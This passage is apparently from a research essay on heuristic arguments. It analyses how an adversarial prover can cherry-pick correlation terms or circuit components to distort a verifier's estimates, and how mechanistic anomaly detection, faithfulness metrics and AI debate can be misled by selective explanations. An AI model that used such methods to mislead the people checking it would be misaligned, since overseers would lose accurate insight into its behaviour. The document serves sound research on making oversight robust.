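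A network of fixed size has a finite number of covariances, so selecting among them can give only a finite number of estimates. These are usually close together because each covariance has a small effect, so a prover can get close to any value within a limited range. In the hundred-input neuron, that range ran from zero to almost twice the true value. If the prover can also select cumulants of every order, the range may be unlimited, because there are infinitely many cumulants and their absolute values need not have a finite sum.

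Christiano and colleagues thought in 2022 that cherry-picking prevents convergence only for "poorly behaved" quantities. They suspected that some analogue of the terms' sizes having a finite sum separates these from the rest, but they didn't know how to define it. Even if they are right, cherry-picking can still distort the estimate of a well-behaved quantity until the list of terms is nearly complete. The hundred-input neuron is well behaved, since listing all 4,950 pairs gives exactly the right variance, but a verifier who stops at the 2,475 pairs the prover chose is still wrong by more than 70%.

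## What limits the prover: impossible estimates, proven bounds and complete sets of terms

In the hundred-input neuron, the prover had to stop after listing 1,250 negative pairs, because listing more would have given the pre-activation a negative variance, which is impossible.

### Impossible estimates

Impossible estimates can arise with only three variables. Christiano and colleagues take X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X with Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y with Z, but nobody has listed X with Z. The task is to estimate the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². Multiplying out the square gives

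E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z)

Sparse propagation uses 0 for the unlisted covariance, so the estimate is −1.2. The error comes from that 0, because the two listed covariances are correct and rule it out.

We can find the values they allow by writing X = 0.9Y + R and Z = 0.9Y + S, where R and S are uncorrelated with Y. R and S each have a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so their covariance must lie between −0.19 and +0.19. Cov(X, Z) is 0.81 plus that covariance, so it lies between 0.62 and 1, and the average of the square lies between 0.04 and 0.80.

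Maximum-entropy completion picks one value from this range. It finds the distribution with the most entropy among those that have the listed covariances, and takes the missing covariances from it. Here it sets the missing covariance to Cov(X, Y) · Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y) = 0.81, which raises the estimate to +0.42. This amounts to presuming that R and S are independent, which Christiano and colleagues think is quite likely the right default for the example. Maximum-entropy completion also guarantees a non-negative estimate for the square of any polynomial in the three variables.

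Counting unlisted covariances as 0 gives worse estimates for longer chains of variables. In another of their examples, five variables each have variance 1, and each has a covariance of 0.9 with the next. This method estimates the variance of y1 − y2 + y3 − y4 + y5 as −2.2. Completion gives variables k steps apart a covariance of 0.9^k, which raises the estimate to about 1. With a hundred variables, the two methods give −78.2 and 5.8.

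For a chain like this, completion takes time proportional to the number of variables. For an arbitrary list of pairs among n variables, Christiano and colleagues estimate that a repair takes time around n², about as long as tracking every pair.

### Consistent lists that still mislead

A prover can badly distort an estimate without producing an impossible one. For example, it could list all 2,475 positive pairs in the hundred-input neuron, leaving the other pairs at zero. By the standard approximation for random matrices, every weighted combination of the inputs would then have a variance of at least about 0.6, if the squared weights add up to 1. Because no combination has a negative variance, the list passes a consistency check, but it raises the estimated mean activation from 0.40 to 0.69. The 625 negative pairs that made the detector's failure look rarer than one in a trillion pass the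 same check.

Completion makes the first of these errors larger. The following calculation isn't in the paper and uses the same approximation. All the listed pairs are positively correlated, so in the maximum-entropy distribution the inputs tend to rise and fall together. It gives each unlisted pair a covariance of about +0.025, although the true value is −0.04. This raises the estimate of s² from 2.98 to about 4.2, and the estimated mean activation from 0.69 to 0.82.

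For the 625 negative pairs, completion raises the estimated probability of failure to about 1 in 3 billion, which is closer to the true figure of 1 in 3.5 million but still too low. In both cases, completion infers the unlisted covariances from the listed ones. This is reasonable if the listed pairs are typical, but a prover can choose pairs that aren't.

### Higher moments

Completion can also fail to exist. Suppose the estimator has every cumulant of a single variable X up to the fifth. The mean is 0, the variance is 1, the fourth cumulant is 100, and the third and fifth are 0. The sixth is not on the list, so it counts as 0. The definition of cumulants then gives E[X⁴] = 100 + 3 = 103 and E[X⁶] = 1,500 + 15 = 1,515, so

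E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200(103) + 1,515 = −9,085

Christiano and colleagues give −8,485 because they use 100 for the fourth moment where their definition gives 103, but this doesn't change the conclusion. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the variance is 1 and the fourth moment is 103, the sixth moment must be at least 103² = 10,609. The sixth cumulant must therefore be at least 9,094, though it has no upper limit.

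No distribution with these cumulants has the most entropy. Replacing a standard normal variable, with a probability of one in a million, with a value very close to +100 or −100 adds about 100 to the fourth moment but hardly changes the variance or the entropy. Using values near ±1,000 with a probability of one in ten billion also adds about 100 and changes the entropy even less. The entropy can get arbitrarily close to that of the normal distribution but can't reach it. The sixth moment grows from about a million to a hundred million and then without limit, so maximum entropy gives no finite value for the gap.

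A related difficulty arises with six variables when the joint distribution of every five of them is known. A maximum-entropy distribution exists in this case, but Christiano and colleagues don't know how to approximate the estimate it gives in polynomial time. They also don't know how to repair higher moments in general without an exponential slowdown. A prover has the most terms to choose from at these higher orders.

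### Cutting off at zero

Christiano and colleagues object to replacing every negative estimate of a square with 0 because this discards the information behind the estimate. The replacement amounts to assuming that the unlisted terms exactly cancel the listed ones. In the three-variable example, this would require Cov(X, Z) to be 0.6, which is outside the possible range, so 0 is also an impossible estimate.

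The cut-off also breaks linearity. The estimate of the square becomes 0, while the estimates of the six terms in its expansion still add up to −1.2.

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem when estimating the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is a sum of products, one for each way of picking one entry from every row so that no two share a column, so it can't be negative if the matrix has no negative entries. They combined three simple estimates by linear regression, but the result was negative for some of these matrices. They rejected the option of returning a fixed constant whenever a matrix had no negative entries, because that would ignore all three estimates in those cases.

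Changing negative estimates of s² to 0 can help a motivated prover. If the prover lists all 2,475 negative pairs, the estimate is 1 − 1.98 = −0.98. A verifier who changes this to 0 will conclude that the neuron's mean activation is 0 and that the detector never fires. This is the lowest possible estimate, and it may be the one the prover wanted. Rejecting the list would be safer, because a negative estimate of s² is clear evidence that the list is bad.

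### Proven bounds

If someone proves that a quantity lies between ℓ and h, an estimator that respects proofs has to stay in that interval. No choice of terms can then cause an error larger than h − ℓ. This guarantee helps only if the interval is narrower than the range of estimates the prover could already reach.

For the hundred-input neuron, bounds that are easy to compute are far too wide to rule out any of the prover's estimates. Someone who knows only the means, variances and weights has to allow for perfectly correlated inputs, which would make s equal to 10. They can then prove only that the mean activation lies between 0 and 5, and the prover's estimates range from 0 to 0.69. The bounds are also too wide for the detector. Even if the verifier knows that the weighted sum has mean 0 and variance exactly 1, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that it exceeds 5 with a probability of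 at most 1 in 26. The prover's estimates of that probability run from 1 in 530 to less than one in a trillion.

Bounds also don't guarantee that an estimate ever settles. Christiano and colleagues show this with the infinite series discussed earlier, taking s = 2/3. Let σ be a function that leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and moves any other number to the nearer end of that interval. The quantity is

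X = inf_n sup_{N>n} σ( Σ f(x)/x^(2/3), for x = 1 to N )

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 at random. The first two symbols pick out the highest level to which the clipped running totals keep returning. Since the series converges with probability 1, that level is simply its total, clipped to the interval. Nobody needs to know anything about f to prove that X lies between −1 and 1.

The prover first reveals negative terms until they add up to less than −100. For X to be above −1, the remaining terms would have to contribute more than +99. Their variance is at most 3.6, so the chance of this is below 0.04%, and a reasonable estimate of X is now almost exactly −1. The prover then reveals positive terms until the revealed total passes +100, which moves the estimate to almost exactly +1. The positive and negative terms each have an infinite total, so the prover can keep moving the estimate between −1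 and +1 forever, whatever the true value of X.

A threshold of 100 is more than the prover needs. At a revealed total of −10, the chance that the remaining terms contribute more than +9 is already below 1 in 50,000. The prover can reach −10 by examining roughly the first 400 terms and revealing the negative ones. Moving the total to +10 requires examining about 2,800 terms, and moving it back to −10 requires about 9,000.

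If the sum is finite, the prover eventually runs out of terms. Suppose the quantity is the sum of 5,000 terms of +0.01 and 5,000 of −0.01, again clipped to lie between −1 and 1, so its true value is 0. The prover can bring the estimate to within about 0.01 of 1 or −1 by revealing terms that total 3 or −3. The first swing takes 300 terms and each later one takes 600, so the prover can manage 16 swings before too few terms are left for another.

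Enforcing proven bounds can even give a prover more arguments to choose from. The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues describes an estimator for boolean circuits, whose nodes are all 0 or 1. The estimator uses linear programming to find estimates that satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs. But uninformative arguments also affect its estimates, so a prover could presumably try irrelevant arguments until one moved the estimate in the desired direction.

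### Tracking every term up to a given order

A verifier can stop the prover from choosing among covariances by requiring all of them. This also rules out the negative variances described above, which come from tracking only some pairs.

Running time rises quickly with the order of the terms. The basic method of Wu and colleagues takes time proportional to L · n^(K+1) to track every cumulant up to order K in a network with L hidden layers of width n. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and ignoring constant factors, this is about 67 million steps for K = 2, 17 billion for K = 3 and 4.4 trillion for K = 4. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, covariances alone take about 10^12 steps, and third-order terms raise this to 10^16. From K = 3 on, storing the cumulants more compactly saves a factor of about n.

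A set of terms that is complete up to order K still omits every term above K. The list of terms that produced the estimate of −9,085 was complete up to the fifth order. In the circuit for z1²·z2², full covariance propagation gave 0 instead of 1 because the answer depended on a third-order term. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the relative squared error on random networks of depth L and width n is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, a bound that grows with depth.

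The verifier also has to fix K in advance. A prover who can choose any K from 1 to 4 can still pick among four estimates, though that is far less choice than the possible lists of pairs would give. If the prover can add selected terms above order K, the prover can cherry-pick those instead, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million groups of three and 175 million groups of four.

### Arguments that survive any addition

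Sometimes an honest party can protect an estimate without listing everything. The first numbered equation in the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues states what this would take. If an informal argument supports the estimate μ for a quantity X, there should be a formal version π of it such that

∃π : ∀{π1, …, πn} ∋ π : Ẽ(X, π1, …, πn) ≈ μ

Here Ẽ is the heuristic estimator. Once it has π, its estimate stays close to μ whatever other arguments anyone supplies, including misleading ones.

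How far a prover can move an estimate depends on the quantity. For example, the presumption of independence gives a probability of about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, that some 256-bit input makes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits, output all zeros. Christiano and colleagues say it is easy to find arguments that change this estimate by something like 2^−256, but an argument that changed it by 2^−128 would be a major development in cryptanalysis. Likewise, a lasting change to the estimated number of twin primes would contradict the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, which appears to agree with the experimental data.

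They expect many quantities to have arguments this strong. They took a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they judged the arguments themselves without a formal standard. The figure also measures how often a persuasive argument exists, which is weaker than showing that the argument would withstand a determined opponent.

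For a plain sum whose arguments each reveal one term, we can calculate how long a protective argument must be. The positive terms it leaves out must have a small total, and so must the negative ones, because a prover can add either group alone. If the terms have sizes 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, listing the first 100 fixes the estimate to within 0.01, whatever their signs. With 5,000 terms of +0.01 and 5,000 of −0.01, an argument must list 9,800 of them to fix the estimate to within 1. For the infinite series with s = 2/3, no finite list is enough.

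In this simple setting, a finite protective argument exists exactly when the sizes of the terms have a finite total. This fits the earlier suspicion about "poorly behaved" quantities. Christiano and colleagues find it disappointing that a provable bound is not enough. The trouble currently seems to them to be confined to poorly behaved quantities, but they have no proof of this. If cherry-picking could prevent convergence for arbitrary quantities, they write, their goal would be impossible and the whole project of formalising heuristic arguments would be in question.

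The hundred-input neuron meets the condition, but an argument that determines its mean activation to within 0.01 can omit only about 60 pairs of each sign, so it must include about 4,830 of the 4,950 pairs.

### How much the terms cancel

What makes the neuron expensive to protect is that its terms nearly cancel. Numerical analysts measure cancellation with the condition number of a sum:

condition number = Σ |terms| / |Σ terms|

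The condition number of a sum bounds how much small relative errors in the terms can grow in the total. It also applies to cherry-picking, because leaving out a term is a 100% error in that term. If the true sum T is positive and the condition number is C, the positive terms add up to T(C + 1)/2, which is the highest estimate a prover can reach by selecting terms. If the prover may leave out any term, the lowest is −T(C − 1)/2.

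| Sum | Total size of terms | True sum | Condition number | Highest estimate ÷ true sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s² of the neuron with 100 inputs | 4.96 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| s² of the neuron with 10,000 inputs | 41 | 1 | 41 | 21 |
| E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] multiplied out, with Cov(X, Z) = 0.81 | 14.82 | 0.42 | 35 | 18 |
| The same average, written in terms of Y, R and S | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows describe the same quantity. With X = 0.9Y + R and Z = 0.9Y + S, the expression X − 2Y + Z becomes −0.2Y + R + S, whose variance is 0.04 + 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.42. No terms cancel now, so no selection of these three can exceed the true variance. The risk from cherry-picking therefore depends on both the quantity and how the sum is written. A verifier can sometimes reduce this risk by rewriting the calculation before asking for terms.

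A condition number of 1 rules out overestimates, but the prover can still lower the estimate by leaving out terms. In Kuang and Lin's network of 100 identical copies, every covariance term is positive, and leaving them all out reduces the estimated mean activation from 0.399 to 0.040. The condition number can also understate how far the prover can move the final estimate when that estimate depends steeply on the sum. With a condition number of 5 for s², the prover could move the detector's failure probability from 1 in 3.5 million to 1 in 530. In a deep network, leaving out one term changes the values of others, so the condition number describes only one layer at a time.

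Christiano and colleagues don't measure this kind of cancellation in any network. A simple way to measure it for a single trained neuron would be to record the neuron's inputs on many examples, multiply each covariance by the two inputs' weights, and compare the total size of these products and the variance terms with their sum. The result could differ greatly from that for random weights. The condition number would be 1 for a neuron that adds up many copies of one signal, and very large for one that subtracts two nearly equal signals. The measurement needs many examples because chance produces small covariances of both signs, which inflate the total size. With 625 examples, the chance error in the covariance of two inputs of variance 1 is about 0.04, as large as every true covariance in the hundred-input neuron.

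## Selected components in circuit explanations of trained networks

For trained networks, the nearest evidence comes from research on circuits. A circuit is a set of a network's components proposed to explain how the network does a task. Researchers test it by disabling all the other components and measuring how much of the network's performance remains. Choosing a circuit is analogous to choosing correlation terms, but these experiments don't test the choice of correlation terms because they don't track covariances. The researchers also aren't trying to mislead anyone. But they have to choose from hundreds or millions of components, and some have measured how the remaining performance changes when the selection favours components that raise it.

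### Ablation and causal scrubbing

Disabling a component is called ablation. The simplest version sets the component's output to 0, but later components may rely on its usual value, so researchers tend to substitute a more typical output. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, score a circuit C by its faithfulness:

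f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance on the task, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit scores 1 if it performs exactly as well as the full model and 0 if it performs no better than the fully ablated model.

Causal scrubbing is a more general test, developed by the AI safety group Redwood Research and influenced by ARC's work on heuristic explanations. Someone first states which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what information they carry. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes how the test then substitutes activations from other inputs to remove every causal relationship that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. If performance drops, the explanation has left something out.

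One proposal for treating causal scrubbing as a heuristic estimator starts by rewriting the network as a tree, so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. By default, every copy receives a different random input, which treats the paths as independent of one another and the output as independent of the correct answer. An argument then lists the paths that must receive the real input, or groups of paths that must share the same random input. The estimate is the network's average performance when run this way. If no paths are listed, the network's answers have no connection to the questions, which is the counterpart of the mean-field estimate. The estimate equals the model's actual performance when every path is listed.

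The verifier has more information here than in the earlier examples because it can run the whole network and already has the correct total. But the total does not show whether the listed components produce it, or whether they also account for untested inputs.

### Negative components

Some components make a network worse at a task, so ablating them improves its performance. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports two such components in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Both are attention heads, which move information between words, and the model has 144 of them. The task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Paul left the office, Paul handed a key to", where the right answer is Anna. The paper measures performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The full model averaged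 3.56.

Three heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, copy the right name to the output. The two negative heads attend to names in the same way but push the output away from them. The researchers speculate that this helps the model hedge its predictions, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. They selected the eight strongest of these as backup heads. Their final circuit has 26 heads, including the negative and backup ones, and its logit difference is 0.46 away from the full model's. A simpler circuit they tested, with no negative or backup heads, was only 0.1 away. By this measure, the simpler circuit is better, although it leaves out two of the heads with the strongest direct effect on the answer.

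These gaps also depend on the type of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retested the 26-head circuit and found that resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating connections between heads instead of whole heads also changed the scores. The replacement value has the same role as the 0 that sparse propagation uses for an unlisted covariance, so a verifier should fix it before seeing the circuit.

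Leaving out a negative component also removes the need for the positive components that would have offset it, so an explanation can leave out both and still match the model's performance.

### An anomaly that a short explanation misses

This matters for mechanistic anomaly detection, one of ARC's intended uses for heuristic arguments. A verifier finds an explanation of why a model does well on a trusted set of inputs. It then applies that explanation to each new input and flags any where the explanation predicts poor performance. If the model does well on a flagged input, it's probably for a different reason than usual.

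In one published example, a model has two positive components, A and B, and one negative component, N. On trusted inputs, A alone accounts for the model's good performance. Adding N spoils the result, and adding B restores it. On an anomalous input, B does nothing and another component, D, takes its place. The published example has no numbers, but as an illustration, A could contribute +3 and N −3 on every input, B +3 on trusted inputs only, and D +3 on the anomalous input only.

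| Components listed | Score on trusted inputs | Score on the anomalous input |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| A, N | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, N | 3 | 0 |
| Whole model | 3 | 3 |

Both A alone and the list of all three explain the trusted inputs perfectly. A search for the shortest explanation, for instance by penalizing description length, will return A alone. That explanation also predicts a score of 3 on the anomalous input, so the verifier doesn't flag it. With the longer explanation, which predicts 0, the verifier detects that the model is relying on something new.

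This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A does contribute +3 and the total is correct, but the short explanation omits that the model normally needs B.

### Circuits that outperform the model

A circuit that leaves out enough negative components can outperform the network it came from. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) used training to remove as many connections as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the full model's. Their plots for GPT-2 small can be read as showing that some circuits score higher than the full model.

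Bhaskar and colleagues also found a circuit in a much larger model, CodeLlama-13B, using 1,041 of its 3.9 million connections. The circuit answered 79.25% of a set of true-or-false logic questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. Despite this similar accuracy, the circuit gave the same answer as the full model only 90% of the time. The researchers warn that even a circuit that reproduces a model's outputs perfectly can misrepresent how the model computes them.

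Some circuits far exceed the full model's performance on a task. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) looked for circuits that handle garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation. In Pythia, the circuit for one type of sentence had a faithfulness of 3.48 and the circuit for another had 0.20, where 1 would match the full model. Both searches allowed negative components, so allowing them doesn't guarantee that a circuit will match the model.

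By 2025, researchers were using "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted components that help the model do well, while others wanted every component with a strong effect in either direction. Mueller and colleagues use a separate metric for each aim. They score each connection by its estimated effect on performance, build circuits of ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and plot faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR), used for the first aim, is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD), used for the second, is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1, and lower is better. Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

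They also select connections by highest score for CPR, so strongly negative ones come last, but by largest absolute score for CMD, so strongly negative ones come early. The results below all use the same scoring method, which approximates ablating each connection separately.

| Task | Model | CPR (highest scores kept) | CMD (largest absolute scores kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | GPT-2 small | 1.85 | 0.03 |
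| Same | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Same | Gemma-2 2B | 3.20 | 0.04 |
| Same | Llama-3.1 8B | 2.08 | 0.01 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | Gemma-2 2B | 1.64 | 0.06 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.00 |

On the name task in Gemma-2, the circuits chosen for high scores had an average faithfulness (CPR) of 3.20. The circuits chosen by absolute score had a CMD of 0.04, so their average faithfulness must lie between 0.96 and 1.04. Both sets come from the same model, task and scoring method, and differ only in how they treat negative scores. Choosing circuits for high scores is the closest counterpart in a trained network to a prover who lists only the positive terms. Overfitting doesn't explain the high average, because the CPR was still 3.03 on a private test set with names that don't appear in the training data.

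On the arithmetic task, keeping the highest scores gave circuits with almost the same average performance as the model. How much selection can distort the score therefore varies greatly from task to task, just as it varied with the condition number of a sum.

The goal of the search also affects the result. Another method in the benchmark is trained to keep the connections that preserve the model's outputs, and its CPR on the name task was 0.97 for GPT-2 small and 0.98 for Qwen-2.5.

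Matching the model's average performance is a fairly weak requirement for an explanation. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* applied causal scrubbing to synthetic networks whose workings were known in advance. The method accepted some wrong explanations because the scrubbed network did better than the original on some inputs and worse on others, and the differences cancelled in the average.

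*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a circuit of attention heads that let a model learn a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. With 79 heads, the circuit kept about 60% of the full model's margin on the task. With 189 heads, it outperformed the full model, while a random set of heads did far worse. The paper takes this as a sign that the circuit is complete within the layers it covers. But if adding the remaining heads lowers the score, their overall effect must be negative, and an account of the model's behavior would have to include that effect.

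### Completeness

Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which they call completeness. A circuit C is complete if, for every set K of its components, the following difference is small:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

Here F is average performance, and ∖K means that the components in K are ablated as well. The motivating example is a model that contains two identical circuits and succeeds if either of them works. An explanation that lists only one of the circuits is perfectly faithful. But if we ablate that circuit in both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left, while the model still succeeds.

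The completeness test detects nothing beyond faithfulness unless components interact, though the paper doesn't mention this. If the effects of components simply add up, removing K changes the performance of the circuit and the model by the same amount, so the difference between them always equals the total effect of the components that the circuit leaves out. A circuit can therefore leave out any group of components whose effects cancel and still pass. In the anomaly example, A alone passes the test on trusted inputs. Ablating A leaves the explanation with 0 and the model with B and N, which also add up to 0. If N had an effect only when A was present, ablating A would leave the model with +3, and the test would reveal that B was missing.

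A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test. Wang and colleagues therefore tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built by a step-by-step search to make the difference as large as possible. The random sets and the classes gave small differences for their circuit and showed that the simpler one was incomplete. But the search found differences of up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, 87% of the full model's logit difference, and similarly large ones for the simpler circuit. If the effects of heads had added up, every set would have given 0.46, so the heads clearly interact. A circuit that passes random tests can still fail badly on sets chosen to make the difference large.

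Later work often uses the same name for a test that takes less computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a circuit is complete if ablating it does as much damage as ablating the whole model. This test takes one measurement instead of millions, but A alone would pass again, because the rest of the model scores 0 without it. *Query Circuits* (2025) points out another limit. A circuit and the rest of the model can both score low, which means only that neither can reproduce the model's behaviour by itself.

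Comparing a circuit with random ones doesn't show whether its components were cherry-picked. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets. This rules out luck as an explanation, but a circuit made up of only the most positive components would presumably outperform random sets as easily.

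Choosing components by absolute score goes back at least to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which did so to include those that inhibit performance. According to the paper, many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but one that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it "strong circuit non-uniqueness" when two faithful circuits share few connections. A prover who only has to show faithfulness can then choose which of the two to present.

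Completeness may be the wrong goal for anomaly detection. If a model has a primary mechanism and a backup that does the same job, a complete explanation must include both, so it also covers inputs that the model handles using only the backup. Those inputs may well be worth flagging.

### Explaining only the positive components

Another proposal is to change the target instead of trying to find the negative components. The verifier first searches for the set of components, of any size, with the highest performance. Under the assumption that the effects of components add up, this set contains every positive component and no negative ones. Its performance, G⁺, replaces the model's own performance as the quantity to explain. The verifier then looks for the smallest set that reaches (1 − τ)G⁺, where τ is a small tolerance.

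In the anomaly example, A and B together give G⁺ = 6 on trusted inputs. With τ = 0.1, an explanation has to reach 5.4, so it must list both. On the anomalous input, A and B give only 3, while the positive components active there, A and D, give 6. The verifier can detect that something is missing only by comparing the explanation with G⁺, because the whole model also scores 3 on that input and would match the explanation perfectly.

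The verifier has in effect already done the most extreme cherry-picking, so a prover no longer benefits from leaving out negative components. The proposal is meant as a simpler alternative to the adversarial game suggested for causal scrubbing, in which opposing sides take turns choosing components. It should be most useful where the positive components alone far outperform the model, and the high CPRs on the name task suggest that such cases exist.

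The proposal's weakness is that it assumes effects add up, which it notes is false in general. If a model has two redundant circuits, either one alone reaches the highest performance, so the smallest explanation lists only one of them. GPT-2 has components that compensate for one another in this way. When Wang and colleagues ablated its name mover heads, backup heads took over.

Knowing each component's separate effect exactly may not be enough to choose a good set. Mueller and colleagues also tested circuits chosen by ablating each connection by itself and measuring the exact effect. On the name task in Qwen-2.5, these circuits had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the approximate method. The exact method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, which may account for some of the difference. But they point out that the effects of ablating connections one at a time may not predict the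 effect of ablating many together.

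## Debate between provers who choose opposing terms

A prover who wants a high estimate gains by leaving out negative terms, and a second prover who wants a low estimate gains by supplying them. An obvious remedy for cherry-picking is therefore debate. The two provers take turns listing terms, and the verifier runs the estimator on everything that either of them has listed. Christiano and colleagues write the resulting estimate as

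max_π1 min_π2 max_π3 … Ẽ(X, π1, …, πn)

where X is the quantity and Ẽ is the heuristic estimator. The high side, which wants a large estimate, chooses π1, π3 and so on, and the low side chooses the arguments in between. Each side takes the other's best replies into account. The verifier may also limit the length of each argument.

Debate works well for the hundred-input neuron, which has 2,475 pairs of inputs that each raise s² by 0.0008 and 2,475 that each lower it by the same amount. A single prover could raise the estimated mean activation from 0.40 to 0.69 by reporting only the positive pairs. In a debate, the prover arguing for a lower estimate answers each positive pair with a negative one, so the estimate of s² stays within 0.0008 of its true value of 1, and the estimated mean activation stays at 0.40.

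In a plain sum like this one, the two sides never compete for the same terms, because neither gains by listing a term that helps the other. Each side lists its own terms from largest to smallest. At any point, the estimate minus the true value equals the total size of the unlisted negative terms minus the total of the unlisted positive terms. If the absolute values of all the terms have a finite sum, both unlisted totals shrink to zero as the debate continues, and the estimate converges to the true value.

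### A few heavy terms against many light ones

The leftovers need not shrink if the sizes add up to infinity. Christiano and colleagues return to the series X = Σ f(x)/x^s, with s between 1/2 and 1, but now each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. These values average 0, and X is still finite with probability 1. Each argument reveals one term, and all arguments have the same length.

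About one term in three is positive, so the kth positive term is near x = 3k. Two terms in three are negative, so the kth negative term is near x = 1.5k. After m arguments from each side, the estimate is roughly

2 Σ 1/(3k)^s − Σ 1/(1.5k)^s = ((2 − 2^s)/3^s) · Σ 1/k^s, for k = 1 to m

The factor in front is positive because s is less than 1, and the sum on the right grows without limit. So the debated estimate goes to infinity even though X is finite.

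For s = 0.75, the factor is 0.14 and the standard deviation of X is about 2.3. The formula gives an estimate of about 5 after 10,000 arguments per side and about 55 after 100 million.

The high side gets ahead because its terms are rarer, so the same number of arguments takes it further along the series. After each side has made 10,000 arguments, the high side has listed the positive terms among the first 30,000, while the low side has reached the 15,000th term. The combined list is complete up to the 15,000th term, but from there to the 30,000th it contains only positive terms. Together, the two sides eventually list every term, but at each stage the high side is about twice as far along.

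The estimate grows without bound, but its steps become so small that a verifier watching it could easily think the debate had settled. At that point, the high side's next argument adds 0.00088 and the low side's reply subtracts 0.00074, so the whole exchange raises the estimate by only 0.00014.

When do the two sides balance? Suppose f(x) is a with probability p and −b otherwise, with ap = b(1 − p) so that the average is 0. The same reasoning gives the factor

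a·p^s − b·(1 − p)^s = ap · (p^(s−1) − (1 − p)^(s−1))

which is positive if p is below 1/2, negative if p is above 1/2, and zero if p is exactly 1/2. Debate therefore favours the side whose terms are few and heavy over the side whose terms are many and light. With the original values of +1 and −1, the two sides cover nearly the same stretch of the series. For s = 0.75, 10,000 arguments a side then typically bring the estimate to within about 0.15 of the true sum.

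In a finite sum, the low side eventually corrects the estimate. If the series stops after 30,000 terms, the high side runs out of terms after listing 10,000, when the estimate is more than 5 too high. The low side then lists its remaining 10,000 terms, which brings the estimate to the exact answer. By then, the estimator has computed every term, which choosing terms was supposed to avoid.

The same imbalance can occur in a neuron. Suppose that 1,650 of the hundred-input neuron's pairs have a covariance of +0.06 and the other 3,300 have −0.03, again arranged at random. The covariances still cancel, so the true mean activation is 0.40. After each side has made 1,650 arguments, the high side has listed all its pairs and the low side has listed half of its own. The estimate of s² is 1.99, and the estimated mean activation is 0.56. Without an opponent, the high side would raise the estimated mean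 to 0.69, so debate removes a little under half of the error.

Giving the low side two turns for each turn the high side gets would restore the balance in both examples. But the verifier would have to know the right ratio in advance, and a wrong ratio would bias the estimate.

Proven bounds don't make debate converge either. Christiano and colleagues note that combining this series with their clipped one, which always lies between −1 and 1, gives a bounded quantity on which a debate would oscillate forever. They don't write out the construction, but one way to build it would be to alternate ever longer stretches of the series, with the heavy terms positive in one stretch and negative in the next. The advantage would then shift back and forth between the two sides, and the estimate would swing between −1 and 1.

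### True terms and false steps

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), but their debaters argue over claims that may be false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with one AI that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewer disputes one library call. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system uses a different version. A human judge then only has to check which version is in use, without understanding the whole program.

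Debate can work because an argument that reaches a false conclusion by valid steps must start from a false claim, and an opponent can point the judge to it. In a debate over correlation terms, there may be no false claim to find. If the high side lists neurons 12 and 87 of layer 3, the estimator itself computes their covariance from the weights. The low side can't refute that number, so it can only list other terms and hope they are large enough to offset it.

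In debates over claims, debaters can also use true statements to serve a hidden aim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies debaters who pursue such aims within the rules, and notes that even an honest debate can disclose information it shouldn't.

### Debating totals

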